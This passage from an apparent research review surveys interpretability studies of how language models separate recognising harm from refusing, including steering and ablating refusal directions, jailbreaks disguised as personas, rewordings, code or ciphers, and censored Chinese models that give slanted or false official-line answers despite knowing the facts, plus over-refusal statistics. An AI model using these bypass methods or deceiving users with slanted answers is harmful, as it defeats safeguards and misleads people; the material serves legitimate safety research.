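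Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to harmless requests could make a model refuse. In Llama 3, at the best layer for each, the harmfulness direction produced refusals 94% of the time and the refusal direction 100%. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction was far less effective than the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a harm signal is sometimes not enough to trigger a refusal, which would fit their view that the two are separate. Their harmfulness direction may also have captured harm less well in those two models. Since either signal could produce a refusal, they needed a test in which harm and refusal would lead to different replies.

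### Reply inversion

In the test, the model receives a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, followed by a question about whether the prompt could cause harm. It must answer "Certainly" if the prompt could and "No" otherwise. A representation of harm should therefore lead the model to say "Certainly", which normally opens a helpful reply, while a tendency to refuse should lead it to say "No".

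| Steering | Request on its own | Request followed by the harm question |
|---|---|---|
| None | Explains how to turn off the lights | "No" |
| Add the harmfulness direction | May refuse | Tends to switch to "Certainly" |
| Add the refusal direction | Refuses | Mostly stays at "No" |

The harmfulness and refusal directions pushed the answer in opposite ways, so they are not stronger and weaker versions of one signal. In the same test on harmful requests, for which the normal answer is "Certainly", subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", and subtracting the refusal direction mostly left it unchanged.

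This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than make a model decline. The evidence that the refusal direction does not represent harm is weaker, because "No" is also a word of refusal. When the researchers subtracted the refusal direction from harmless requests, the models tended to answer "Certainly", even though the requests had not become more harmful. The direction evidently affects which word the model chooses, and a push towards "No" could hide an increase in how harmful the model represents the request as being.

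The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the harm question. They added the refusal direction to the whole input, including the template, because adding it to the request alone had almost no effect. They also had to word the question differently for different models, which sometimes answered the original request instead of the question.

The test's one-word format may also affect its result. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that requiring a model to answer multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge with a letter suppresses refusal. If requiring "Certainly" or "No" does the same, harm and refusal may be easier to separate in this test than in conversation.

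Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, repeated the test on newer models. Steering along the harmfulness direction flipped 33% of the replies from Qwen2.5-14B and 23% of those from Llama-3.1-8B. But in a stricter run, which fixed the steering strength and included a random direction for comparison, the harmfulness direction flipped none of Llama's replies and if anything pushed them towards "safe".

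### Harm signals when the reply is wrong

Zhao and colleagues turned their score into a detector called Latent Guard. It averages the score at the end of the request across the layers and flags the request as harmful if the average is positive. It needs only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples and no separate model. The team compared it with Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to classify unsafe text. The table gives the percentage of requests that each detector classified correctly.

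| Model | Harmless but refused: Latent Guard | Harmless but refused: Llama Guard 3 | Harmful but answered: Latent Guard | Harmful but answered: Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0 | 84.4 | 93.9 | 45.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.5 | 50.0 | 59.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 91.6 | 50.0 | 54.6 | 59.4 |

The results are clearer for over-refusal. When the models refused harmless requests, they had represented most of those requests as harmless, so Llama 3 probably hadn't misclassified options trading as violence. This agrees with the behavioural evidence that particular words and phrases can trigger refusal by themselves.

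The results for harmful requests are more mixed than the paper's title suggests. According to the detector, in 41% of the cases where Llama 3 answered a harmful request, it had not represented the request as harmful. For Qwen2, the figure was 45%. Some of these cases may be detector errors, since its cut-off of zero was chosen for convenience rather than tuned.

Latent Guard also did worse than Llama Guard 3 on several other tests. The Qwen2 version caught 53.5% of harmful requests wrapped in elaborate role-play, and Llama Guard caught 91.4%. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, the Llama 3 version caught 31.7% of the unsafe messages and Llama Guard 47.2%. The Llama 2 version caught 72.7%, but it labeled only 35.3% of the safe messages as safe. On an OpenAI moderation test, the Qwen2 version caught between 20% and 51% of the harmful texts, depending on the category, and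 Llama Guard between 50% and 94%. After the researchers added a few examples from the relevant category, the Qwen2 version caught between 83% and 95%.

A likely reason is that models represent different kinds of harm differently. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for refusal directions. Subtracting this harmfulness direction from requests involving hate, harassment and violence changed every answer in the reply-inversion test to "No", while subtracting the direction for political campaigning changed only 32% of them. The model seems to distinguish many kinds of harm but refuse them all in much the same way, so a detector built from one set of harms is likely to miss others.

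Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the models on between 50 and 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to comply with new harmful requests, but their recognition of harm, as measured by their harm scores, barely changed. The refusal direction also remained and could still make the models refuse harmless requests, though slightly less effectively than before.

### What a small cosine shows

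Several later studies have also found low cosines between harm and refusal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) compared a multilingual model's harm direction with the change in activations that accompanies a refusal, and found a cosine no higher than 0.10 at any layer. The model detected harm in its middle layers, in a form shared across languages, and produced the refusal in its late layers. The harm signal was stronger in English than in the Indian languages tested, which may be one reason models refuse harmful requests less reliably outside English. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) also measures harm and refusal separately, and traces harm information to early attention layers, which carry information between tokens.

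Reblitz-Richardson's measurements show that the similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions depends heavily on where in the text each is measured. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the harmfulness direction at the end of the request had a cosine similarity of 0.16 with the refusal direction at a later position. The similarity was 0.49 when the refusal direction came from the reasoning that the model writes before its reply. It was 0.98 when both directions came from the end of the request, because the prompts used to compute them largely overlapped.

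In all four models that Reblitz-Richardson tested, activations at the template token varied along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, compared with more than 33 for tokens inside the request. Activations with so few dimensions can't carry much of the request's content. A direction computed from them will therefore tend to be nearly at right angles to one computed inside the request, whether or not the model uses harm to decide on refusal. So despite their flaws, the steering experiments are better evidence than the cosine similarities.

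### Changing one signal at a time

If harm recognition and refusal are separate, it should be possible to increase either one without the other. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested both cases in *Knowing without Acting*. They computed a "recognition axis" by comparing harmful with harmless prompts while the parts of the model most involved in refusal were switched off, to keep refusal from affecting the result. They computed an "execution axis" by taking the effect of those parts on harmful prompts and subtracting their effect on harmless ones. The cosine between the two axes was about −0.9 in early layers and close to the cosine between random directions in deep layers.

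They then wrote 100 ambiguous prompts, half asking for stories and half for instructions, and steered the models along the recognition axis. One prompt asked for an effective way to silence somebody, which Llama-3.1-8B normally read as asking how to politely request quiet. In a separate test, they steered the models along the execution axis on harmless prompts. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Read as harmful, no steering | Read as harmful, recognition steering | Of those, refused | Harmless prompts refused, execution steering |
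|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 42 | 9.5 | 96 |
| Mistral-7B | 27 | 74 | 93.2 | 42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 96 | 93.8 | 18 |

(The last column is for prompts from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. On a second set, the figures were 64, 6 and 28.)

Wu and colleagues describe this as a double dissociation, but only Llama behaved as that would require. In Mistral and Qwen, making the model represent a prompt as harmful nearly always made it refuse, as a safety-trained model should. The Llama result also has another possible explanation. Steering made its stories darker, adding a smell of burning rubbish to a calm scene by the water, and a chatbot has no particular reason to refuse to write a gloomy story. In another experiment, the researchers switched off a model's refusal components and strengthened its recognition of harm, and it never refused. This shows that refusal needs those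 components, but not that recognition has no effect on them in an intact model.

Reblitz-Richardson approached the question from the other side, by removing the refusal direction and testing the models on moral judgements. OLMo-3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, was almost unaffected, with accuracy going from 75% to 73%. In Llama-3.1-8B it fell from 75% to 60%, far more than after removing random directions. So the model in which Wu and colleagues could raise recognition without causing refusal is also one in which removing refusal damages judgement. A full double dissociation in Llama looks doubtful. (Experiments that remove weights instead of directions, described in a later section, give another way to test for one.)

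These differences may come from what each model uses to decide whether to refuse. Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of closely matched requests, swapped only the part of their activations that carries moral content, and measured how far the model's moral judgement and its tendency to refuse changed. In OLMo-3, the swaps reproduced 66% of the full effect on judgement but only 24% of the effect on refusal, roughly what a single harm direction could account for. In Llama, the figures were 79% and 85%. OLMo's refusals therefore seem to depend on a narrow cue for harm, and Llama's on much of what it represents about right and wrong. However, the OLMo result comes from 42 pairs, too few to be sure that the gap between judgement and refusal is real, and OLMo rarely refuses.

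### Separation by layer, and harm recognised too late

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the separation also depends on layer depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions were close together around layer 12 of 32 and moved apart in the late layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, their cosine similarity stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network. These low values are hard to reconcile with the paper's comparison of five model families, which lists Qwen among the models with more entangled directions and Llama and Gemma as having the cleanest separation.

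To study the model while it writes, the researchers also averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of each reply and computed new harmfulness and refusal directions from them. They then examined harmful requests disguised in three ways that had got past the models' training. In Llama, requests that gave the model a persona still produced a strong harm signal but a weak refusal signal. Requests reworded to sound innocent suppressed the harm signal, and requests disguised as computer code produced little of either signal.

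The harm signal returned once the model began replying. It was strong for the persona and reworded requests and moderate for the ones in code. Probing only at the end of a reworded request would have wrongly suggested that the model had missed the harm, which it registered a little later, in its own text. This evidence is partly circular, because the researchers computed the new harmfulness direction by comparing harmful replies with harmless ones, and a model in the middle of a harmful reply is bound to resemble the harmful group. In Llama, though, the direction also aligned with the one from the end of the request, so it probably reflects more than the subject of the reply.

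HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, is a training method that tries to close the gap. For a harmful request, it measures how far the activations point along the harmfulness direction and how far they point along the refusal direction, and applies the penalty

max(0, m − harm score) + max(0, m − refusal score)

where m is the level that both scores should reach. If m were 0.5, a request with a harm score of 0.6 and a refusal score of 0.1 would incur a penalty of 0 + 0.4. The model can reduce the penalty only by strengthening its refusal signal. For harmless requests, the penalty applies to any positive score. The method does the same with the activations from the reply, trains the model on examples of refusals, and keeps its replies to harmless requests close to the original ones.

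After this training, the share of disguised harmful requests that succeeded fell from 43% to 9% in Llama and from 63% to 13% in Qwen. Refusals of harmless XSTest questions also fell, from 10.9% to 3.5% in Llama and from 9.1% to 2.6% in Qwen. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data cut Llama's harmful replies to 16%, but more than doubled its refusals of harmless questions, to 24%. Part of HARC's advantage may come from keeping harmless replies close to the original model's, which ordinary fine-tuning did not do.

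Training can therefore narrow the gap between recognising harm and refusing. It works best when the model already recognises the harm. Requests disguised as code, which produced little harm signal before the training, still succeeded afterwards 29% of the time in Llama and 34% in Qwen. Chua and colleagues also found that anyone with access to the weights could undo the coupling between recognition and refusal with a little further training.

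### Questions that have no answer

A model might recognise things other than harm without acting on them. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) studied questions that break a formal rule and so have no valid answer. For example, the cotangent of −540° is undefined, but models sometimes reply that it is 0. Du and Hu asked whether such models fail to notice the problem or notice it and answer anyway.

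They tested 11 models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on pairs of answerable and impossible questions in mathematics and programming. They took each model's activations from before it had written anything and removed the main ways answerable questions vary, such as topic and format. They then computed the average difference between impossible and answerable questions. Along the direction of that difference, a randomly chosen impossible question scored higher than a randomly chosen answerable one about 94% of the time.

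The direction overlapped little with the one for safety refusal. Its mean cosine with the refusal direction, computed by the method of Arditi and colleagues, was 0.087, with a range of 0.020 to 0.130 across the 22 combinations of model and subject. Without the step that removes shared variation, the mean was 0.240, and one combination reached 0.781. Du and Hu attribute about four fifths of that larger figure to features such as topic and format.

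The two directions might not align simply because a question about cotangents has nothing in common with a request for a weapon. Du and Hu therefore computed another direction from the impossible questions alone, by comparing replies that pointed out the problem with replies that answered anyway. Its cosine averaged 0.40 with the impossibility direction and 0.08 with the safety refusal direction. Recognising that a question is impossible is thus partly connected to saying so, and hardly at all to the kind of refusal that safety training produces. None of the impossible questions in the samples they checked drew an outright refusal.

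Steering showed that the impossibility signal can affect replies. Adding it made Mistral-7B treat more answerable questions as invalid, and subtracting it made the model answer more impossible ones. These changes were 33 to 44 percentage points larger than with a random direction. In several other cases, steering had a weaker effect or worked in only one direction, and in Qwen3-14B it failed in both directions on mathematics. Du and Hu call the confident wrong answers a failure of routing, meaning that the model has the information but doesn't turn it into the right kind of reply.

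They also compared six models with their pretrained-only versions and found low cosines there too. They conclude that the separation largely predates the training that teaches models to refuse. But a model that hasn't learned to refuse has no refusal for the direction to represent. In the pretrained-only versions, the "refusal" direction is the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, so the low cosine shows only that harm and impossibility are different subjects. The original 2024 direction could represent either a judgement of harm or an impulse to decline, and that ambiguity remains when later studies use it for comparison.

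## What happens between recognising a political topic and answering about it?

Censorship in Chinese-developed models gives researchers a natural experiment for studying what happens between recognising a topic and answering about it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that Chinese rules require AI services to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability, so researchers know roughly which topics are off limits. They can also check answers against the historical record, which shows, for example, that the Chinese government sent troops against protesters at Tiananmen Square in 1989. Models mostly either refuse harmful requests or comply with them, but they respond to questions on these topics in several other ways, including with false statements.

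### Detect, route, generate

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, divides the process into three stages. The model first detects the topic, meaning that its activations distinguish a sensitive question from other questions. It then routes the topic to a kind of response, such as a refusal, a factual answer or a slanted answer that follows the official line. Finally, it generates the text. Researchers can measure detection with probes and read the text directly, but they have to infer routing from interventions that change the response and leave detection intact. Frank offers the three stages as a description and accepts that other internal arrangements could produce the same results.

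The March 2026 study covered nine open-weight models from five developers. Eight are Chinese, and the ninth is Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. For the probes, Frank used 24 questions on six sensitive topics, including Tiananmen, Tibet and Xinjiang, and paired each with a control question on a different topic. A second set of 32 questions, ranging from neutral to provocative, tested how the models replied. Each of these had a Western parallel, such as the Kent State shootings for Tiananmen. Another 16 questions were in Chinese.

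### What a perfect probe score is worth

Probes distinguished the sensitive questions from the controls with 100% accuracy at every layer Frank tested, but probes that separated questions about food from questions about technology also scored 100%. In Qwen3-8B, so did probes trained on shuffled labels, which marked questions as "sensitive" or "control" at random.

The probes could do this because they had far more multipliers to adjust than examples to fit. Frank had 48 questions, while a probe on Qwen3-8B has 4,096 multipliers, one for each number in an activation. Suppose two questions have the activations (1, 2) and (2, 1). A probe with the multipliers −1 and 1 gives them scores of 1 and −1, which separates them perfectly. If the labels are swapped, the multipliers 1 and −1 work just as well. With at least as many multipliers as examples, a probe can nearly always fit any set of labels.

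A fairer test is to train the probe on five topics and try it on the sixth. Probes trained on random labels fell to about 50% on new questions, no better than guessing, because random labels have no pattern to carry over. With the true labels, probes scored between 93.8% and 100% on the held-out topics in the eight models tested, so they must have detected something that the sensitive topics share.

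These scores are probably a little too high, because Frank reported the best layer for each model and chose it using the same scores. The score for GLM-4-9B, from the Chinese company Zhipu, drops from 94.8% to 78.8% when averaged over a band of middle and late layers. Some topics also had only one sensitive question and one control. The controls were about subjects outside Chinese politics, so a probe might have succeeded partly by detecting that a question was about China, whether or not the model represented it as sensitive.

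Frank arranges the evidence that a probe can provide into four levels:

1. The probe separates its own training examples. This shows only that the two groups differ in some way.
2. The probe works on a category it has never seen, so the model represents something more general than the individual topics.
3. Removing the direction that the probe found changes the model's behaviour, so the model uses it.
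4. The way the model fails after the removal shows what else the direction carried.

Many published studies stop at the first level, according to Frank. Even the second level doesn't show whether a model is censored, since probes did as well on Phi-4-mini as on Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, even though the two models answer quite differently.

### The same topic, different replies

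Human reviewers labelled 32 Chinese-language answers from each of four models. The table shows their labels alongside the probe scores. All figures are percentages, and one answer can have several labels.

| Model | Probe accuracy on held-out topics | Accurate | Official line | Evasive | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0 | 3 | 94 | 12 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 93.8 | 0 | 78 | 41 | 0 |
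| GLM-4-9B | 94.8 | 88 | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| Phi-4-mini | 99.0 | 34 | 9 | 59 | 0 |

Probe accuracy doesn't predict how the model replies. The "evasive" column is the least reliable, because a second reviewer often disagreed with the first about it. They agreed completely about refusals and fairly well about the official line.

Frank's example of detection without routing is Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI. Probes could read the topic from its activations, but it refused none of the English questions and only one of the 16 Chinese ones. Frank concludes that training never gave Yi a censorship policy, but the evidence for this is thin. Frank left Yi out of the main results because of problems with the data, and never scored its answers for slant. Yi shows that detection need not lead to refusal, but it may still have slanted its answers, since a model can stop refusing and still follow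 the official line.

GLM-Z1-9B, also from Zhipu, is a better example of routing. It gave detailed and historically accurate answers to all 32 English questions, including provocative ones about Tiananmen. In Chinese, it refused three or four of the 16 questions (two tables in the study give different counts), on Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. Ignorance can't explain those refusals, because the model had supplied the facts in English. Phi-4-mini also refused a few questions in Chinese after refusing none in English, so refusing only in Chinese needn't be a result of censorship training. But Phi refused only provocatively worded questions, whereas some Chinese models refused plain factual questions about the same topics.

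### Recognising a distinction and refusing anyway

Liu and colleagues varied the political setting of a request instead of its language. They wrote lawful, non-violent requests, such as one for help with a petition, and set each in China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place, changing only the city names and the word for the government. Kimi, a Chinese chatbot, gave a practical plan for organising the petition in a Canadian city but pointed the user to official channels when the city was Chinese.

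Four Chinese-developed models refused 86.1% of requests about China, 24.0% of those about a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those about a fictional place. Four American models also refused requests about China most often, but at a rate of only 22.9%, and they refused almost none of the others.

The Chinese-developed models also refused requests that involved organising people more often (59.7%) than requests that only expressed an opinion (32.6%). The gap remained even when the requests supported the government. Political scientists have found a similar pattern in Chinese censorship of social media, which tolerates much criticism but suppresses posts that could lead to collective action.

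The models were less selective than those censors, though. They refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anybody. To test whether the models could tell criticism from mobilisation, Liu and colleagues asked them only to classify the same requests. Three of the four models never refused this task, and they correctly labelled 95.2% of the critical requests as non-mobilising. The fourth, ByteDance's Doubao, declined to classify some requests, all of them about organising people in China.

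This compares comprehension directly with engagement and rules out the simplest explanation for the refusals. The comparison is inexact because the classification test was in Chinese and the 42% comes from English requests. As in the smart-glasses study, the models may also have drawn the distinction only because they were asked to.

When Liu and colleagues repeated the main experiment in Chinese, the models often deflected instead of refusing, either by referring the user elsewhere or by giving heavily hedged help. Such replies made up 23% of the political answers in Chinese and 2% in English, so a tester who counted only refusals would have greatly overestimated how cooperative the models were in Chinese.

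### Slanted answers in place of refusals

Counting refusals can also be misleading over time. Frank compared three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models on the 16 Chinese questions and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash score the answers for slant, leaving out refusals. Scores ranged from 1, for a neutral account, to 5, for pure talking points that deny established facts.

| Model | Released | Refusals out of 16 | Average slant of the other answers |
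|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |

A test that counted only refusals would rate the newest models as the least censored, even though every answer they gave scored the maximum for slant. The same models scored about 1 on the Western parallels, such as Kent State.

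Refusals rose before they fell to zero, and the whole change involves only a handful of answers. Frank had found elsewhere in the study that such small samples can mislead. In a wider screen of models, one version of Kimi seemed to censor Chinese topics 88 percentage points more than Western ones on eight questions, but only 9 points more on 32. The slant scores also depend on a judge that overreports slant. In a related task, Gemini labelled 43 of 96 answers as evasive in the Communist Party's favour, but a human reviewer agreed about only 14 of them.

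In a much larger study, *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in models that take images as well as text. They collected 2,412 answers from each of four Qwen generations and scored refusal and slant separately.

| Model | Refused (%) | Slanted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0 | 4.8 |
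| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0 | 21.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6 | 33.0 |

The slant rates here are far below Frank's maximum scores, probably because most of the prompts were requests to describe a picture. The rates are also likely to be underestimates. Three human experts labelled a sample of 200 answers, and the judge model flagged only 44% of those that most of the experts considered slanted. When it flagged an answer, it was right 86% of the time.

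The models differ in size and design as well as age, and four generations are too few to establish a trend, so it is impossible to tell from these results what Alibaba changed. But the study does show that the usual methods are poor at detecting slant. A detector that searches for phrases typical of refusals caught 73% of the refusals but only 4.6% of the slanted answers. One slanted answer described tanks on a Beijing avenue as a "military parade" that conveyed national pride.

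That answer raises the same problem as the Toyota table. A model might call the scene a parade because it recognised the picture and followed the official line, or because it saw tanks on a wide road and guessed. Yang and colleagues therefore also named the subject in words, without a picture. Slanted answers rose from 9.8% with the picture to 36.5% with the name, and another 25.0% of the replies to the name were refusals. Failure to recognise a picture can't explain slant when the question names the subject. But it may explain much of the apparent honesty about pictures, since a model that doesn't recognise an event can't give a slanted account of it.

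The researchers also reduced 14 well-known pictures to silhouettes. The outline of a photograph from the 1989 hunger strike still produced slanted answers in 9 of 54 trials, while the outlines of a cat, a child and a formal portrait produced none. Slant therefore seems to depend on recognising the subject, and it can persist even when nearly all visual detail is removed.

As in Frank's study, the language of the question mattered. Slanted answers made up 16.0% of replies to Chinese prompts and 5.9% of replies to English ones. The increase appeared in all nine models, including two from outside China, so it could come partly from the Chinese text in their pretraining data, not only from later training to follow the official line.

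### Removing the political direction

The third level of Frank's ladder requires an intervention, so Frank computed a direction from the sensitive and control questions and removed it from four models as they answered. According to the paper, this eliminated censorship and produced accurate answers in three of them.

The answers improved only slightly after the attempt to remove censorship. Human reviewers labelled 32 answers from the three successful models before the removal and 32 after it. Accurate answers rose from 15 to 17 and partly factual ones from five to seven, while evasive ones fell from six to four. Changes this small could easily be due to chance. There was also little censorship to remove, since 20 of the original 32 answers were already accurate or partly factual and at most one was a refusal.

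Qwen3-8B, the fourth model, stopped refusing, but only 1% of its answers were accurate. It substituted Pearl Harbor for Tiananmen, and Waterloo for the Hundred Flowers campaign, a brief period in the 1950s when Mao invited criticism. Frank writes that 72% of its answers contained a wrong event or a wrong date, but the table of results gives 39% for wrong events and 20% for wrong dates, a total of 59%. The total reaches about 72% only if it includes another 14% that were generic filler and didn't address the topic. A further 19% were garbled.

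Frank's explanation is that the direction in Qwen3-8B carried both facts about the events and the instruction to censor them, so removing it removed both. The fourth level of the ladder is meant for this case. The explanation may be right, since removing a direction for safety refusals from the same model produced no wrong events. But that removal produced no accurate answers either, and both removals led to so much garbled text that general damage to the model is hard to rule out.

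Two other checks also offer limited reassurance. Four of the eight Tiananmen questions used to choose how strongly to intervene on Qwen3-8B were also used to measure the result, so Frank repeated the test with separate questions. The model refused none of these even without the intervention, so the test could not show whether the intervention reduces refusals. The large effect also came from a direction specific to Tiananmen. A direction computed from a broader set of eight topics lowered Qwen3-8B's refusals only from 23.6% to about 18.4%.

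Other researchers have had more success in reducing refusals. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), of the company Multiverse Computing, tested activation steering on a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters. Their judge could count deflections and official-line answers as refusals, which phrase detectors miss. Steering cut the refusal rate on sensitive questions about China from 92% to 24%, while the model still refused 99% of a separate set of harmful requests.

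That combination suggests that political and safety refusals can be separated in a large model. The result depended on the method, however, as seven other versions of the steering lowered refusal of harmful requests to between 81% and 92%. In two models with 4 billion parameters, even the best version lowered it from 98% to 78% in one and from 99% to 55% in the other. García-Ferrero and colleagues suspect that smaller models represent all refusals in much the same way. They did not check whether the new political answers were true.

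Frank's own comparison of directions is inconclusive on this point. In four of five models, the political direction was nearly at right angles to the safety-refusal direction. In GLM-4-9B, the cosine between the two in an early layer was 0.93 with one set of political questions and 0.16 with another. As with the separate directions for harm and refusal, the result depends heavily on how researchers compute the directions.

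Researchers can also interfere with detection itself. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) edited the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to erase the information that distinguishes political prompts from non-political ones. The model's refusals of politically sensitive prompts fell from 63% to 15%. Recognising that a prompt is political therefore seems to contribute to refusal in at least one American model. Some of the fall may be due to damage to the model, because the refusal rate leaves out nonsensical replies, and the same erasure stopped a related safety classifier from working at all. Yadav and colleagues deliberately left slanted answers out of their study.

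### Gates and amplifiers

If routing is a real step in the computation, some part of the model should perform it. In *How Alignment Routes* (April 2026), Frank looked for that part among the attention heads, the small components in each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 of them.

The search used 120 pairs of questions, each with one sensitive question and a matched control. The model begins an ordinary answer to the control, and the drop in that beginning's probability after the sensitive question measures how far the model has turned away from answering. Frank then swapped the activation of a single head between the two questions. If using the head's control activation on the sensitive question shrinks the drop, the model needed that head to turn away. If using its sensitive activation on the control produces a drop, the head can help start the turn.

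One head in layer 17, which Frank calls a gate, did best on the two tests combined. It sits just after the layers where the signal for a sensitive topic forms, and it attends to the sensitive words in the question. Later heads, the amplifiers, attend more to formatting and strengthen the push towards refusal. When Frank switched off the gate, five of the six later heads tested contributed less to that push. Two other small models, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, had a similar arrangement in different places.

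In Qwen3-8B, the gate's own effect accounted for only 1.1% of the drop on the first test and 0.3% on the second. The highest figure for any gate was 8.5%, in Gemma. The effect in Qwen was too consistent to be chance. Frank ran the swap on only ten of the 1,152 heads, so there may be a stronger gate among the rest.

Tests on actual replies also suggest that no single head determines whether the model refuses. Frank gave Phi-4-mini harmful requests, and human reviewers labelled 33 replies under each condition. With the model intact, all 33 were refusals. Switching off the gate left 32, and switching off five heads in the same layer left 30. Refusals fell sharply, to 8, only when Frank intervened on ten heads spread across several layers. In Gemma, even intervening on several groups of heads had almost no effect, and 29 of 30 replies were still refusals.

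The gate had its clearest effect on behaviour in a test with coded messages. Frank used examples to teach the models a simple substitution cipher, then sent them requests written in it. The models mostly treated the requests as puzzles to decode, and Phi-4-mini refused none of 120. When Frank gave Phi's gate the activation from the same request in plain text, an automatic check counted 58 refusals. The same experiment on Qwen3-8B produced no refusals. Nobody checked these counts by hand, but the Phi results suggest that the cipher kept the topic from reaching the gate in a form it could use. Some of the missing signal appeared in layers after the gate, but it is unclear whether the model had understood the request by then.

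This account leaves out a lot. About 23% of the direct push towards refusal in Qwen3-8B came from the feed-forward blocks, the other main component of each layer, and Frank did not break these down further. More importantly, the gate and amplifiers concern refusal, and in one test Qwen3-8B refused only 9 of 120 political questions, with eight of those nine about Tiananmen. Frank also used human labels to check only whether the model refused or not. The experiments therefore don't explain how a model that recognises a topic comes to give the official line on it, as the newer Qwen models mostly do.

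### What censored models still know

A model that recites the official line may never have learned the facts, if its training data was censored too. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) tests this by trying to recover the facts from two Qwen3 models. Researchers usually test methods for recovering hidden knowledge on models they have trained to hide something, such as a secret word (a later section covers these), but an artificial secret may be easier to find than a real one.

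The researchers started with 960 questions on 12 censored topics and kept 90 that Qwen3-32B answered badly. Many of its answers were false, but some were correct, which was the first sign that the model contained information it usually left out. The researchers then compiled over 1,500 facts from the answers of GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model, and had another model check them. They asked the censored models each question ten times and counted a fact as recovered if the answers stated it more often than they contradicted it.

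Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the smaller of the two, gave 26% of the facts. The researchers then trained it on general examples of honesty, in which an assistant answers truthfully despite instructions to deceive, or admits to an earlier deception. None of the examples concerned the censored topics, but the model gave 73% of the facts afterwards. It must therefore have learned what happened in Tiananmen Square and Xinjiang before this training. It may still have withheld some of the remaining 27%, or never have known them.

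Honesty may not fully explain why the training worked. Training on ordinary instructions and replies also made the answers more truthful, although less so. Putting 16 questions and answers earlier in the conversation helped too, even when they were random chat unrelated to honesty. Both methods might simply weaken the habit of censoring. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the models had the knowledge than of what kept it out of their answers.

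Another successful method omitted the chat template. The researchers wrote the start of a document in which a "Chinese AI" gives an evasive answer, a commentator criticises it, and an "Unbiased AI" is about to reply. The model then continued the document, often with accurate information. This method and the 16 examples also worked on three much larger models: DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. No method removed all the false answers.

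The models could often recognise their own falsehoods as well. When the researchers presented an answer as another model's work and asked whether it was accurate, the model that had written it did nearly as well as GPT-4.1-mini. Probes did about as well in the smaller model and somewhat worse in the larger one. The team had trained them on pairs of identical statements that followed an instruction to be either accurate or inaccurate, with no mention of China. (*Telling FIBS* (2026), another study of probes for deception, also uses political censorship as a test. It drops refusals and keeps only answers that a judge can call truthful or deceptive.)

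A model that recognises one true statement about a topic may not recognise another, so one correct result doesn't show that it will favour the truth about the rest of the topic. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) examines the probabilities a model gives to true and false statements rather than its replies. An 8-billion-parameter model gave a higher probability to the true statement that the government used troops against the Tiananmen protesters than to three false alternatives, but it failed on the true statement that China censors discussion of the massacre.

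Several tools failed. Earlier studies had uncovered hidden knowledge by having a model write the user's next message, on the theory that its training to conceal things covers only the assistant's replies. On the two Qwen3 models, this produced less honest text than asking the question directly. Casademunt and colleagues also tried a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into thousands of separate features, and found that most of the features merely reflected the words in the input. Asking for a confession worked on Qwen3-32B but produced more false alarms. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

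## Can a model lose the ability to write harmful content and still recognise it?

Some brain injuries leave patients able to follow speech but barely able to produce it, and neurologists use such cases to work out which abilities depend on separate parts of the brain. Researchers can deliberately damage a language model in a similar way by setting some of its weights to zero, called pruning, and then test what it can still do.

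In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model needs the same weights to write a harmful answer as to recognise a harmful request. They pruned Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B.

### Choosing the weights

The method needs examples of harmful replies, which safety-trained models rarely write. The researchers therefore disabled refusal in a copy of each model and collected its replies to 412 harmful requests. They then estimated how much each weight in the original model contributes to those replies.

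The estimate uses the loss, which is the same logarithmic penalty as in pretraining, added up over the reply. The gradient for a weight is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Each weight gets the score

score = weight × gradient of the loss on the harmful reply

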